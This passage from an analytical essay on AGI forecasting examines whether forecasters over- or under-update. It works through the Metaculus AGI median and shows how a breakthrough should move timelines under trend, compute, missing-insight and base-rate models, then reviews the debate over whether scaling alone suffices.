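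Suppose a forecaster's probability goes from 0.3 to 0.6, back to 0.3, up to 0.6 again and back to 0.3. The square of each change is 0.09, so the total movement over the four changes is 0.36. The uncertainty was only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 at the start, and it has not fallen, because the forecaster is back at 0.3.

A faultless forecaster could swing like that by chance, even though it looks like overreaction. Someone at 0.3 has up to a 50% chance of reaching 0.6. From there, the chance of returning to 0.3 can be as high as 57%, because the probability that the event won't happen has to rise from 0.4 to 0.7, and 0.4 ÷ 0.7 = 0.57. The chance of two round trips can therefore be as high as about 8%, so up to eight in 100 faultless forecasters might swing like this, and people would notice those eight. For a forecaster who starts at 50%, the strictest limit that Augenblick and Rabin report proving allows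 movement of about 2.07, or 23 swings of 30 points each, before a single series is significant evidence of bad updating at the usual 5% level. They suspect that about 15 swings would be enough. No single series can prove that someone moved too little.

Luck tends to cancel out over many independent questions, so the average is much more informative. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. These forecasters moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. People who moved a lot on one event also tended to move a lot on others, which suggests a lasting habit. On a large sports-betting exchange, movement almost equalled the fall in uncertainty once the researchers removed very rapid price changes that looked like noise.

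The test is hard to apply to AI timelines because it needs probabilities, and most published timelines are dates. A forecast that keeps swinging between 0.01 and 0.99 is very odd if it is a probability, but ordinary if it estimates a quantity that could fall anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000. Similarly, we can't tell whether a five-year change in a date is large without knowing how wide the forecaster's distribution is.

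The test's other weakness is that it is designed to detect people who drift back towards 50% too readily, and it can misclassify steady movement in one direction. Suppose someone goes from 10% to 50% in four equal steps. Critics might call this sluggish, since each step seems to be catching up with old evidence. But the movement is only 0.04, while uncertainty has risen from 0.09 to 0.25, so by this measure the forecaster has moved too much.

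### What the Metaculus series shows

Since August 2020, Metaculus has asked its users the same AGI question, Barnett's (2020) *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* The question requires a single system with several abilities. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, these include withstanding questioning by someone trying to expose it as a machine, assembling a car from instructions, and showing expertise in many fields.

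| Date of reading | Median forecast for AGI | Middle half of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Mid-2057 | |
| July 2023 | October 2031 | |
| December 2024 | January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | |
| Late 2026 | April 2030 | |

The first two rows come from The Decoder, and the March 2026 figure comes from Longterm Wiki's copy of the question page. The others come directly from Metaculus.

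Accounts of the earlier years conflict. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* puts the median about 50 years away in 2020, which agrees with Ord's account. But in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), a forum thread, one reader recalls a median of 2032 in August 2020 that rose to 2047 by October 2021. That thread was probably about an easier question on "weakly general" AI, written by Anthony (2020). Another reader in the thread described the test as four tasks that AI had almost solved, which would have been an unlikely thing to say in 2022 about the harder question, since it involves assembling a car. If the thread was about the easier question, the median for the harder one did move much earlier between 2020 and mid-2023.

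A forecaster who updates too slowly keeps moving in the same direction, because each revision takes in only part of the evidence. The Metaculus median has shown no such trend since July 2023. It has moved later, earlier, later again, and then earlier twice.

One can roughly apply the tests to the probability of AGI by April 2030. Drawing straight lines between the published points gives about 40% in December 2024, 50% in February 2025, 33% in October 2025 and 50% in late 2026. The movement is about 0.07, and uncertainty has hardly changed. A faultless forecaster could have up to a 39% chance of making these three moves, so they are not evidence of bad updating.

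The forecast changed more than the median's return to April 2030 suggests. In February 2025, Metaculus users gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving before 10 October 2026, and it did not arrive by then. If they had learned nothing else, their new median would have been the date by which they had originally given AGI a 62.5% chance of arriving (the lost 25% plus half of the remaining 75%), which was around 2033 or 2034. By keeping the median at April 2030, they in effect moved their forecast three or four years earlier.

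The much bigger fall between July 2022 and July 2023 has three possible explanations.

One possible explanation for a fall in the predicted date is that forecasters were catching up with evidence they should have used earlier. Commenters on an early 2023 forum post, *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10*, disagreed about such a fall. One fitted a straight line through forecasts made since the start of 2022 and found the predicted date moving 16 years earlier per year, which implied that AGI would arrive by Halloween 2023. Another replied that the same data could also fit a single steep revision in early 2022 with little change since. A steady fall would mean that forecasters could have predicted their own revisions, whereas a single steep revision could be a sensible response to news.

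The second explanation is that there were several real surprises, including Minerva's result on the MATH benchmark, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some people who followed AI closely also had a respectable argument for longer timelines. OpenAI had calculated that the computing power used for training was growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, a single training run would have cost about $1 trillion by 2025, so growth would have had to stop before then. The true rate was slower, a doubling every six to ten months, which left room for growth to continue. Later research also found that extra computing power was more useful than people had thought.

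The fall in the Metaculus median for AGI, from 2057 in July 2022 to October 2031 a year later, is compatible with good forecasting. We can't infer from the earlier median what chance users then gave AGI by October 2031, but suppose it was 15%. A year later it was 50%. A faultless forecaster at 15% has up to a 30% chance of ever reaching 50%, so this would have been a large surprise but not an incredible one. Hundreds of people made the revision, but they were reacting to the same news, so their forecasts together provide little more evidence than one person's.

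The third explanation is that different people were answering. Metaculus calculates the community prediction as a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. As a rule of thumb, about √n new predictions can substantially change the median on a question with n forecasters. The AGI question had 1,437 forecasters in December 2024 and 1,499 by February 2025, and over that period its median date moved earlier by almost two years. Since √1,437 is about 38, the 62 newcomers could have caused that move even if nobody else changed their mind. The same could have happened in 2022, when both AI and forecasts about it were attracting attention.

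Other Metaculus questions give little sign that forecasters generally move too slowly. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found that six of seven AI events with predicted dates happened early, but events that are running late can't yet be counted. Among 16 questions about quantities, which don't have this problem, AI progress was faster than expected in eight and slower in eight.

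Grilo (2023), in *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, ran the movement test on 5,335 Metaculus questions, using the second half of each question's life. Movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by about 25% overall and by about 50% on the 199 questions about AI. Grilo could not reject the hypothesis that the predictions were updated correctly, but tested the questions one at a time and averaged the results, which makes it hard to detect a small bias that many questions share. Predictions that moved more were also less accurate, but hard questions probably produce both more revisions and more mistakes, so updating may not have made the predictions worse.

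The 2022–23 fall in the public medians was probably a mixture of real surprise and late reaction, but the medians can't show how much of each. To separate the two, we would need the histories of individual forecasters who gave probabilities for the same fixed date throughout.

### Events that a forecaster had already allowed for

Scott Alexander's argument against learning much from dramatic events follows the same averaging rule. In his COVID example, a proven laboratory leak raises the forecast for the next decade from about 21% to 27.5%, while a decade without one would lower it to about 20%. The rise is larger than the fall but less likely, so the two balance on average.

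Alexander's main example is the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Beforehand, someone could have counted small and large attacks, extended the pattern, and estimated that an enormous one would happen perhaps every 50 years. That person could have decided how much protection this justified and kept to the plan when the attack came. Instead, he thinks, governments and the public went from ignoring the danger to seeing terrorists everywhere.

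Alexander also thinks that overreacting to one event leads people to overreact to the next. When Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, members of the effective altruism movement, which he had supported, concluded that they should denounce suspicious chief executives early and that companies need strong boards. Then OpenAI's board tried to remove its chief executive and failed, and many drew the opposite lessons. Alexander thinks people develop good judgement about such events by studying many of them.

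Besides events that had seemed almost impossible, his exceptions include events that expose a fault in the forecaster's model, for example if a new group with different aims turns out to be responsible. They also include events that help people act together without telling them anything new. Many people in Hollywood already knew about sexual abuse there, but after the accusations against Harvey Weinstein they could expect others to support a campaign against it.

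Some of Alexander's readers objected that most people have no such model before an event makes them think about it. A large revision after a single event can indeed be correct if the person knew very little beforehand. The person in the COVID example had already narrowed the chance of a leak to either 10% or 33% per decade. Someone evenly split between 1% and 30% would raise their estimate from 15.5% to 29% after one leak, because the leak almost rules out the lower rate.

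This applies to the AI researchers who in 2023 moved their dates earlier after thinking seriously about the question for the first time. A large change was reasonable for them, but that doesn't mean someone who already had a detailed forecast should have moved as far.

Other readers questioned whether one event leaves the chance of the next unchanged. A successful terrorist attack can show other terrorists what works, so the old rate of attacks may no longer apply. An AI breakthrough can likewise change the rate of later breakthroughs by attracting money and researchers to the new method. A forecaster who had expected the breakthrough but not the investment that followed would still have reason to revise their forecast.

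## How far does a breakthrough move the date under different models of progress?

A forecast can be consistent and still move by the wrong amount after a breakthrough. To work out the right amount, a forecaster needs a model of what separates today's AI from AGI. Forecasters have mostly used four models. The first extends a trend in what AI can do. The second compares the computing power AGI would need with what developers can afford. The third counts the ideas still missing, and the fourth uses little more than the fact that decades of effort haven't produced AGI.

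### Extending a trend

This model needs a measure of progress and a guess at the level that would amount to AGI. The rest is division:

wait = distance left ÷ pace

Suppose AGI is 12 years away at the current pace. A level jump worth two years of progress leaves 10 years. If the pace doubles instead, the remaining progress takes half as long, which leaves 6 years. The table adds a shorter and a longer starting point.

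| Wait before the breakthrough | After a level jump worth two years | After the pace doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 12 years | 10 years | 6 years |
| 40 years | 38 years | 20 years |

A one-time jump worth two years of progress brings AGI two years closer in every forecast, but a doubling of the pace moves the date more the further away AGI was expected to be. Two forecasters who agree that a breakthrough doubled the pace can therefore both be right when one moves the date by 2 years and the other by 20, because they started with different timelines.

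Usually nobody knows yet whether the pace has changed. Someone who is 30% confident that it has doubled, and otherwise expects no change, has an expected wait of 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 12 = 10.2 years. That is 1.8 years shorter than the wait without a breakthrough, almost the same reduction as from a jump that is certain to bring the date forward by two years. But the median stays at 12 years until a doubling is more likely than not, so a forecaster who publishes only a median will seem to have ignored the breakthrough.

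The effect also depends on how long the faster pace lasts. If the pace doubles for two years and then returns to its old level, the date comes only two years sooner. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that he leaned towards expecting a temporary speedup like this from reasoning models, because companies couldn't keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly. No slowdown has appeared since, but his argument was a sensible reason not to immediately halve the expected wait.

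One result is rarely enough to establish a jump in progress, let alone to distinguish a jump from a faster pace. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13. That is 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress if each doubling takes four months, so an interval this wide could obscure a jump worth a whole year. Even with more data, it may be unclear whether the pace changed suddenly or gradually. Epoch AI's method for detecting accelerations assumes that the pace changed on a single date, though Epoch acknowledges that real accelerations might be more gradual.

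The model's main weakness is that nobody knows what level of a measure amounts to AGI. Even for the narrower goal of automated coding, Kokotajlo was unsure whether AI would need an 80% success rate on tasks of one month or of 100 years. The longer tasks are 1,200 times as long, which is about ten doublings, or 3.4 years if each doubling takes four months. A new method can also raise the level that amounts to AGI if it improves test scores more than real work, and that cancels part of the gain. Kokotajlo doubted that he should keep the same target once the time-horizon trend had steepened.

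Trends also end, and every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* extrapolates AI companies' revenue, then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. A breakthrough that doubled revenue overnight would bring that date forward by only six months. As a rule of thumb, the post suggests expecting a trend to last about as long as it already has, so a trend of a few years is weak support for a 12-year forecast.

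### Effective compute

Cotra's 2020 model starts with estimates, based on biology, of how many calculations it would take to train the kind of AI she was forecasting. One estimate came from the calculations a human brain performs in a lifetime, and another from all the calculations that animal brains performed during evolution. Epoch AI's review of timeline models gives the full range as 10²⁴ to 10⁵² calculations. Cotra weighted the estimates and worked out when developers could afford that much computing, given their spending, the price of computing and the efficiency of their methods.

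Since these quantities multiply, the model works in logarithms:

wait = log(compute needed ÷ compute available) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

GPT-3 took about 10²³ calculations to train in 2020. If AGI needs 10³⁵, training compute must grow from that level by a factor of 10¹², which takes 12 years at tenfold growth a year. A new method that makes training more efficient shortens the wait by log(efficiency gain) ÷ log(yearly growth factor) years.

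| One-off gain in efficiency | Time saved if effective compute grows 10× a year | Time saved if it grows 3.6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 6 months | 10 months |
| 10× | 1 year | 1.8 years |
| 100× | 2 years | 3.6 years |

A given gain saves less time when everything else is improving quickly. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer provided a 7.2× gain, equal to nearly two years of progress in methods alone. But developers were also buying much more computing power, and when overall growth is tenfold a year, a 7.2× gain saves about ten months.

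Even ten months may be too much, because the yearly growth rate already includes the usual supply of better methods. Suppose efficiency normally triples each year as part of the tenfold growth. A new method that triples efficiency in a year with no other improvements only matches the usual rate, so the forecast shouldn't change. If efficiency instead rises tenfold that year, only the gain beyond threefold is unexpected, and it moves the date about six months earlier.

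The forecast also depends on the gain at the scale of AGI, which can differ greatly from the gain in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a model trained with only 10¹⁶ calculations, all the improvements in methods over about a decade might come to 20×, less than the 32× that steady improvement in computer chips would have given over ten years. With about 10²² calculations, the switch from LSTMs to transformers alone was worth 352×. A forecaster who measures a new method at 8× in a small experiment would take 11 months off the wait, but if the gain at the scale of AGI turned out to be 352×, the right reduction would be two and a half years.

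A lasting change in the rate of progress matters more. If efficiency began to grow sixfold a year instead of threefold, with hardware and spending as before, effective compute would grow 20-fold a year and the 12-year wait would shrink to 9.2 years. Cotra's model underestimated the growth of effective compute. She assumed roughly 3.6-fold a year, but the review of her model on Astral Codex Ten reports about 10.7-fold. Growing by a factor of 10¹² would take 22 years at the rate she assumed and 12 years at the reported rate.

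Most of the error was in the efficiency of methods. She had expected it to improve by about 30% a year, but it tripled each year. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for advanced AI because researchers couldn't directly measure that goal and work towards it. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones like the image test.

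Critics had mostly attacked the biological estimates, which turned out to matter little. Scott Alexander finds that the extreme estimates roughly cancel out and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date. When John Crox put measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, the date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. A model with so many parts can depend almost entirely on one or two rates. Because Cotra had entered those rates as single values instead of ranges, her model gave less than a 10% chance of timelines as short as those now common.

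Davidson's version added the effect of AI on AI research. The AI Futures Model also includes this effect, but it estimates the compute needed by extending the trend in METR's time horizons rather than by comparison with the brain. In its simulations, AI first automates coding, then the judgement needed to choose good experiments. After that, AI improves itself at a speed that depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

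This feedback shortens the wait a lot but barely changes how much time a one-off gain saves. Suppose AGI is 12 years away at today's pace, and each year's worth of progress at that pace lets AI speed up research by another 10% of today's pace. The wait is then 7.9 years. A breakthrough worth one year of progress at today's pace cuts it to 6.9 years, saving about a year, because it skips the first year's worth of progress, which would have been the slowest. A breakthrough that strengthened the feedback, so that AI added 20% each time instead of 10%, would cut the wait to 6.1 years, saving nearly twice as much.

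How a model handles feedback can matter as much as a new method. With Kokotajlo's settings in December 2025, the model's forecast for automated coding was 2029 if each doubling of the time horizon came faster than the last, and 2034 if every doubling took equally long. If every doubling took four months, the pace since reasoning models appeared, the forecast was 2030.

All these models assume that enough effective compute will produce AGI, which is their main weakness. Cotra allowed for a different kind of breakthrough, which would lower the cost of training from an impossible level to a feasible one. If AGI needs one of those, the formula gives no useful answer, because no amount of growth in effective compute will produce AGI until somebody finds the breakthrough.

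### Counting the missing insights

The Median Group, a small research organisation, built a model for that situation. The model treats progress as a list of fundamental insights and assumes researchers find them at a steady rate. To estimate the rate, the group listed past discoveries at least as important as the LSTM and fitted a straight line to the record since 1945. The user supplies a probability distribution for the share of the necessary insights researchers have already found.

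The forecast depends almost entirely on that share. If researchers have found half of the insights in the 81 years since 1945, they need another 81 years, but if they have found only 5%, they need more than 1,500. When Epoch AI used a distribution that allows for very long lists of insights, the model gave AGI only an 8% chance by 2050 and a median date after the year 3000.

A small example shows how a breakthrough works in this model:

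expected wait = expected number of missing insights × average time per insight

Suppose AGI needs either 3 more insights or 12, with equal probability, and researchers find one every five years on average. The expected number is 7.5 and the expected wait is 37.5 years. Once researchers find one, 2 or 11 remain, so the expected number falls to 6.5 and the expected wait to 32.5 years.

That calculation assumes the breakthrough is not evidence about which list is right. This is reasonable if we know only that another insight has arrived, because insights arrive at the same rate in both cases. But what the new method can do may be evidence about the list's length. Suppose it unexpectedly works in many different fields, and the chance of this was 40% if the list was short and 10% if it was long. The short list is then four times as likely as the long one, so the expected number of insights left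 is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 11 = 3.8, and the wait falls to 19 years. Of the 18.5 years saved, 5 come from the discovery itself and 13.5 from the evidence that fewer insights remain.

By the same reasoning, a breakthrough can push the expected date of AGI later. Suppose the new method exposes problems that nobody had noticed, and that this is four times as likely if the list is long. The expected number of problems left is then 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 11 = 9.2, and the expected wait rises to 46 years.

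The five-year interval is a guess with some historical support. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander lists the landmarks on the way to today's language models. The four most recent are deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024, with an average gap of just under five years. His full list also includes neural networks in the 1950s and networks with several layers in 1967, which raise the average to about 13 years. At that rate, 7.5 missing insights would take nearly a century.

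This sensitivity to what counts as an insight is the model's main weakness. A researcher can describe the same advance as one idea or as five, and the number of ideas still missing is even harder to count. The assumption of a steady rate is also doubtful, since discoveries may slow down after the easiest ones are made, or speed up as the number of researchers grows. Epoch AI's staff gave the model only 3% of the weight when they rated five timeline models in 2022. The model is still useful because a forecaster who uses it has to separate the progress a breakthrough made from what it revealed about the remaining distance.

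### Starting from the record of failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research became a field. Each year this person learns how much labour and computing power AI research has used, and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson asks what probability this person should assign to AGI being built by 2036.

His starting point is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for events whose underlying probability is unknown:

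chance that the next trial succeeds = (successes so far + 1) ÷ (trials so far + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next trial will succeed from the results of past trials. If each year of AGI research counts as a trial, and all 64 through 2020 failed, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66, or 1.5%. The chance of 16 more failures is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. AGI would therefore have about a 20% chance of arriving by 2036.

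Davidson rejects this figure because the rule implies that the field's founders in 1956 should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed so fast. He therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, written as 1/N. After n years without success, the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n).

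He prefers an N of about 300, which means even odds of success within roughly 300 years. He based this on rough comparisons, including 11 ambitious goals in science and engineering that took a median of 75 years. After 64 years of failure, this gives AGI a yearly chance of 1/364 and a 4% chance of arriving by 2036. The failures barely lower the estimate, because 64 years without success is unsurprising if the expected wait is centuries.

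The formula can also reflect how firmly the forecaster holds the first estimate. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a hundred failures lower the estimated chance of success from 1/100 to 1/200 for someone who uses the formula above, but only to 1/110 for someone who gives each failure a tenth as much weight.

Trials can also be counted by research inputs instead of years. If each 1% increase in the total labour spent on AI research is a trial, Davidson's central estimate rises from 4% to 8%. If each 1% increase in the compute used to train the largest system is a trial, the estimate is 15%. He gave these three versions equal starting weight, reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at a combined estimate of 8%. Other settings that he found plausible gave between 1% and 18%. For someone who could rule out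 AGI before the end of 2025, the combined estimate fell to 4.6%.

A single breakthrough has little direct effect on this calculation, because Davidson deliberately excluded all evidence about AI's methods and achievements. The year of AlexNet, for example, counts as one more year without AGI. But a breakthrough can affect the result indirectly by attracting money for compute. Suppose each doubling of compute is a trial, the next one has a 1 in 60 chance of producing AGI, and developers will manage ten doublings in the next ten years. The chance of AGI in that time is then 14%. If the breakthrough attracts enough investment for 20 doublings in the same period, the chance rises to 25%.

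Davidson meant his result as a starting point and expected forecasters to add the evidence he had left out. Someone who starts from 4.6% and sees a breakthrough with a likelihood ratio of 3 should move to 13%. The main weakness of the approach is that the excluded evidence, by late 2026, includes almost everything people know about what AI can do. The starting point should therefore count for much less than it did in 2021.

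Rules based on waiting times can go wrong in the opposite direction. Scott Alexander estimates that the next advance as big as the transformer is about nine years away, with a 25% chance that it comes within three, because the transformer is nine years old. By that logic, if such an advance came tomorrow, people should expect another within days. Davidson warns against this reasoning by pointing out that nobody expects a month-old building to stand for only one more month. Alexander treats nine years as an upper bound because the field now has far more researchers, but that doesn't remove the problem. Just after a breakthrough, the average gap between past advances is a better guide.

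### The same breakthrough in four models

The results are easiest to compare side by side, with Davidson's in percentages because his model allows for AGI never arriving.

| Model | Before | After a one-off advance | After a larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 12 years | 10 years (a jump worth two years) | 6 years (the pace doubles) |
| Effective compute | 12 years | 11 years (a tenfold gain in efficiency) | 9.2 years (efficiency grows 6× a year, up from 3×) |
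| Missing insights | 37.5 years | 32.5 years (one fewer to find) | 19 years (the list also looks shorter) |
| Record of failure | 14% within ten years | 14% | 25% (compute doubles twice as often) |

The one-off advance brings AGI zero to five years closer. To justify a much larger revision, a forecaster has to believe that the breakthrough changed the pace of progress or revealed how far away AGI already was.

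### Changing the weights

Few forecasters trust a single model completely, and a breakthrough can change how much they trust each one. Suppose someone thinks the trend model and the insights model are equally likely to be right. Their expected wait is the average of 12 and 37.5 years, or about 24.8 years. Then a method appears that works in many fields. The chance of this happening was 75% if the trend model is right and 25% if the insights model is right, the latter being the average of 40% with the short list and 10% with the long one.

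- The advance itself leaves 10 years in the trend model and 32.5 in the insights model, an average of 21.3.
- The short list is now four times as likely as the long one, so the insights model gives 19 years and the average falls to 14.5.
- The trend model is now three times as likely as the insights model, which gives 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 19 = 12.3 years.

The wait fell by 12.5 years, from 24.8 to 12.3, but the advance itself accounts for only 3.5 of those years. The other nine come from changing our minds about which model of progress is correct. Two people who agree on what the new method can do could therefore still disagree by nine years about how much it shortens the wait.

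The effect also appears with weights that real forecasters chose. In 2022, Epoch AI's staff rated five models by how much they trusted each one's assumptions and methods. The models were Cotra's, Davidson's, the Median Group's, one about when scientists could simulate a whole human brain, and one about how often the world economy has switched to a faster kind of growth. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that a breakthrough is three times as likely if Cotra's model is right as if any of the others is.

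| Model | Chance of advanced AI by 2050 | Staff weight in 2022 | Weight after the breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's effective compute | 47% | 50% | 75% |
| Davidson's record of failure | 11% | 28% | 14% |
| Economic growth | 8% | 16% | 8% |
| The Median Group's insights | 8% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Brain simulation | 25% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Weighted average | | 29% | 38% |

(Epoch AI's own average was 27%, probably because it used fitted curves.) The average rises by nine points although none of the five models' forecasts has changed. By comparison, a tenfold gain in efficiency would save 1.8 years at the growth rate Cotra assumed, which would add at most about two points to the average.

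These weights are matters of opinion. Three of the people who supplied them gave Cotra's model 76%, 42% and 83%, and each person's weights alone would have given averages for 2050 of about 38%, 26% and 41%. Epoch AI warned that the results depended heavily on such choices, and even more on the method of averaging.

Davidson's model is also hard to reweight after a breakthrough. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the breakthrough if the model is right. That probability can't be calculated from a model that ignores AI's methods, so the forecaster has to get it from somewhere else. It seems better to use Davidson's figure as a prior, as he intended, than to average it with models that already include the evidence he left out.

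Weights can also shift as years pass without AGI. Davidson considers someone who in 1956 gave equal weight to three views, under which the chance of AGI in the first year was 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. By 2020, because AGI had not been built, this person should have cut the weight on the most optimistic view from 33% to about 7%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if the weights had stayed equal.

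Averaging assumes that only one of the models is right. Some of them may instead describe different routes to AGI, in which case the fastest route sets the date. Yudkowsky made this argument against Cotra's forecast, reasoning that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, somebody would probably find a better one first. Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2040 through more compute and a 20% chance through a new idea. If these routes are independent, the combined chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%, compared with an average of 25%. So a breakthrough that opens a new route should raise the probability of AGI by a given date, even if the old route looks no better.

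Correcting a badly built model can also move the date further than any new evidence. With Lifland's settings, the AI Futures Project's date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers moved from January 2027 in its earlier model to December 2031 in the new one. About two of those five years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then, partly because the old model contained a bug and ignored diminishing returns. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did counting the compute that experiments need. Measurements showing less progress than expected added only about 0.6 years. Lifland then set his own median for automated coding a year and a half later than the new model's date, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and possible data shortages.

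## Does deep learning's success show that no further breakthrough is needed?

The trend and effective-compute models give the right date only if more of what already works will produce AGI, while the insights model requires that somebody still has to invent something. Deep learning's record since 2012 should help decide between them, and people on both sides cite it.

### Three hypotheses

- Scaling is enough. Developers can reach AGI with today's combination of deep learning and reinforcement learning if they add computing power, data and ordinary engineering.
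- AGI needs one or two new ideas, each about as important as the transformer or reasoning models.
- AGI needs many new ideas.

The record fits the second hypothesis at least as well as the first, since scaling worked partly because developers kept finding better methods to scale. They have scaled up enormously since 2012, but they have also adopted the transformer, training on human feedback, and reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that developers who had stuck with LSTMs would have needed about 352 times as much computing power by 2023.

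The first two hypotheses may also imply similar dates. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to build up to large models. They have now done that, so a company that found a better method in 2030 could use it to train a full-size model almost immediately. He also expects companies to have a stock of untried proposals, which they would test within months if scaling stalled. This is a good argument about ideas that already exist in rough form, but it applies much less to an idea nobody has had, or one that needs data nobody has collected.

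### The case for scaling

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that building human knowledge into AI systems always helps at first, then holds progress back, until a method that can use much more computing power overtakes it. He names search and learning as the two kinds of method that can do this. He bases the argument on 70 years of AI research, with examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers first tried to build in what people know. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, for instance, entrants that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more computation.

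In the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the writer Gwern Branwen drew a stronger conclusion from GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many adjustable connections as GPT-2 but almost the same design. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it specifically to do so. Gwern argued that a network with a suitable design will keep acquiring more sophisticated abilities as it grows, because those abilities help it predict its training data. People who took this argument seriously in 2020 were better prepared for the next few years than most of the forecasters in Steinhardt's contest.

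Sutton's essay, which readers often treat as support for Gwern's conclusion, compares general methods with hand-built knowledge. General methods can win that comparison every time and still fall short of AGI until someone finds a better one. Sutton himself thinks a better one is needed. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he has called language models a "dead end" for superintelligence. They use massive computation, as his essay recommends, but they get most of their knowledge from text that people wrote.

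### What the critics think is missing

Sutton's main complaint is that language models do not keep learning once people are using them. Further training on new material can make a network forget what it knew or lose its ability to learn. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), a summary of an earlier talk, adds world models, planning and learning how to generalise to what he says AI needs. A world model is an agent's internal model of how things work, which it can use to predict the results of its actions.

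That sounds like many missing ideas, yet Sutton is fairly optimistic. In the May 2026 lecture, he imagined a core design that would fit in about five pages of code. He also said that the field had needed reliable continual learning for 40 years and still lacked it, which was the main reason he had no large-scale example to show. He has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such agents. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast about the company, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence and calls forgetting "totally curable", which would be much easier to believe if there were a large working system.

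Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, also thinks that language models lack a proper model of the world. He expects AGI to come from a different kind of deep learning, and has raised over a billion dollars for a laboratory to pursue it. The psychologist Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Since reasoning models appeared, he has argued that they vindicate this view, because many of them write and run code as they work. His argument has some force for coding agents, but Wiblin reports that the OpenAI model that settled a well-known geometry question in May 2026 did so without mathematical software.

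François Chollet, a software engineer, has focused on learning from few examples. In 2019 he published ARC, a set of grid puzzles, each with its own rule, for which the solver sees only a few worked examples. GPT-4o solved about 5% of them. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 reasoning model solved 76%, and Chollet accepted this as a real advance in adapting to new problems. He added that more computing power would not have brought GPT-4 to that level. If he was right, the improvement came from a new method, as the second hypothesis predicts.

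Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, has changed his mind the most. In June 2025 he wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts and choose clips (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He rated their work five out of ten. A new employee might start at that level and improve with practice, but the models didn't, so he lengthened his AI timeline.

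Patel (2025) turned this into an argument against short timelines in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were buying practice environments to teach models to use web browsers and Excel. Patel thought this training would soon be pointless if the companies were close to a system that learns as people do.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he explains that he still thinks AI is worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job, for example. But he expects AI to become good enough at AI research to produce more general systems itself. That prospect also answers his December 2025 argument, because training a model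 on narrow skills is worthwhile if one of those skills is AI research.

Patel uses the transformer as evidence that such research may not need rare genius. Sholto Douglas, a researcher he knows, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier because ideas such as attention already existed. AI is good at combining existing ideas and trying them persistently. But the example is weaker than it looks, because the right ideas to combine are much easier to see once someone has combined them.

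### The blockers that fell

Sceptics in 2025 also made testable claims. Wiblin recalls that people in a series of Patel's interviews argued that AI could not do significant jobs until it was 100 times more reliable, could learn continually, or had some other major design improvement. In October, Karpathy forecast a ten-year wait. Useful coding agents arrived within two months, apparently without a new idea.

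LeCun had given a mathematical reason to expect long tasks to defeat language models. If each step has a probability e of a fatal mistake, then

chance of finishing n steps = (1 − e)ⁿ

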